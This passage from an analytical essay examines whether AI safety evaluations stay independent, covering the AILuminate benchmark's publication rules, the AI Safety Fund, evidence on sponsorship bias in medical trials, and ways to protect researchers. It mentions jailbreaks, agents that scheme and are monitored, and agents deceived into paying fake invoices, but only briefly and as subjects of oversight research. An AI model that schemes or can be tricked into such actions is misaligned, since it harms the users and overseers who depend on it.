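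MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. This stops a company from advertising a flattering practice score, but it also stops an independent researcher from publishing a bad one for that company's chatbot, even with a full description of the method. MLCommons could let researchers publish such scores if they are labelled as unofficial.

By May 2026 MLCommons had tested 109 models. In June it offered results in English and French and was still working on Chinese and Hindi. Its test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, was a draft that did not name the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model it covered did worse under attack. Buyers would learn a lot from jailbreak results that named the models.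 MLCommons was also still developing its tests for agents, so AILuminate could not show whether a purchasing agent would pay a fake invoice.

### The AI Safety Fund

Companies can also pool their money so that no researcher depends on just one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as donors, along with three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn, but not how much each gave.

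The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, at first administered the AI Safety Fund independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so it now manages money meant for independent research on its own members' products.

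In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for agents that scheme, and SecureBio to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The Forum said it had used "a rigorous review process" but didn't name the reviewers, say whether any worked for its members, or explain whether Meridian had chosen any of the recipients before it closed.

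The fund has already produced tests that developers and regulators can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to check whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The Forum also supported benchmarks on bacterial threats.

Such tests are valuable, and philanthropic donors might have chosen the same topics. But the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cyber security, agents and synthetic content, so a researcher who wanted to check whether developers keep their safety promises would have had to fit the idea under one of those headings. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects, which will give it more say over what gets studied. Outsiders could judge the selection better if the Forum named the reviewers' employers and summarized the topics it rejected.

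### What sponsorship does to medical studies

Researchers have measured the effects of sponsorship much more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research.

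Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to match their results (0.70 to 0.98). The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether sponsored studies differed.

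The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. According to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), a sponsor can also influence a study through how it frames the question or designs the comparison. For example, it might compare its new drug with too small a dose of a rival's.

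In the university's announcement, Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review rated the evidence as only moderate in quality for favourable results and low for conclusions. Companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that are likely to succeed, which could explain part of the difference.

The main lesson for AI is that a careful study can still favour its sponsor. For example, researchers could accurately test a sponsor's prompt filter on a few old attacks, then write in the summary that it is effective against prompt injection in general. A reader who checked only the measurements would find nothing wrong.

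The figure of 1.27 does not apply directly to AI testing. A drug trial often compares a sponsor's product with one alternative, whereas a benchmark such as AILuminate covers many companies, and the sponsor's competitors have reason to complain if the test is unfair. Other researchers can also repeat many AI tests within days if they have access to the model, while a drug trial can take years. But a developer can train a model on leaked test questions, and a drug company has no equivalent way to prepare a drug for a trial.

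No published review seems to have measured the effect of sponsorship across AI safety studies. Researchers could start with cases where a developer and an independent group ran the same test on the same model with the same settings, and check whether the developers' scores were consistently better.

### Matching the remedy to the dependence

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
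| Disclosure | Hidden funding and hidden contract terms | The dependence itself |
| Hidden test sets | Developers who prepare a model for the test | Trust in whoever keeps the questions |
| Pooled funds | Reliance on one company's money | Interests that all the donors share |
| Publication rights | A sponsor's veto over results | The sponsor's choice of topic; hope of another grant |
| Legal protection | Threats of lawsuits or closed accounts | Lack of money; access to unreleased models |
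| Public funding | Reliance on industry money | Access to models; political pressure |

Disclosure has to cover more than the sponsor's name. When Epoch first named OpenAI as a funder, it did not tell readers that OpenAI had access to the solutions. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance address another part of the relationship by promising that sponsors get no editing rights. A fuller disclosure would state how much the sponsor paid, what it could see and when, and whether it could delay or block publication.

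Hidden test sets also give more power to the people who keep the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of private evaluators that hide some or all of their process. Outsiders could not easily tell if such an evaluator scored a developer's model too generously. An independent auditor could check the hidden questions, and the evaluator could publish old questions after replacing them.

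Researchers can use the funding contract to protect their right to publish. It could give the sponsor 30 days to comment on a draft, and somewhat longer to fix a flaw that attackers could exploit, but no right to stop publication. A researcher who hopes for another grant might still soften the conclusions. Longer grants would reduce that pressure, because the researcher would not have to apply again right after publishing findings that the sponsor dislikes.

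Legal protection matters most to researchers who work without a company's invitation. A supplier's terms of use may forbid them from trying to deceive an AI agent, even though they have to do so to find out whether it pays fake invoices. The supplier could promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they use their own test data and report dangerous flaws privately before making them public. An outside body should decide who qualifies, since a supplier could otherwise exclude its critics. Researchers would still need the supplier's cooperation, or a law, to test a model before release.

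Public money frees researchers from company sponsors, but the government that provides it may have its own preferences, as the White House did when it recommended removing certain topics from NIST's framework. Public money also doesn't guarantee that the published results will be useful. According to Kaiyom and colleagues, Britain's AI Safety Institute reported test results for five models in 2024 without naming them. A company choosing between those models could not have used the results. Governments that fund such tests could require the institute to name the models, while letting it withhold details that would help an attacker.
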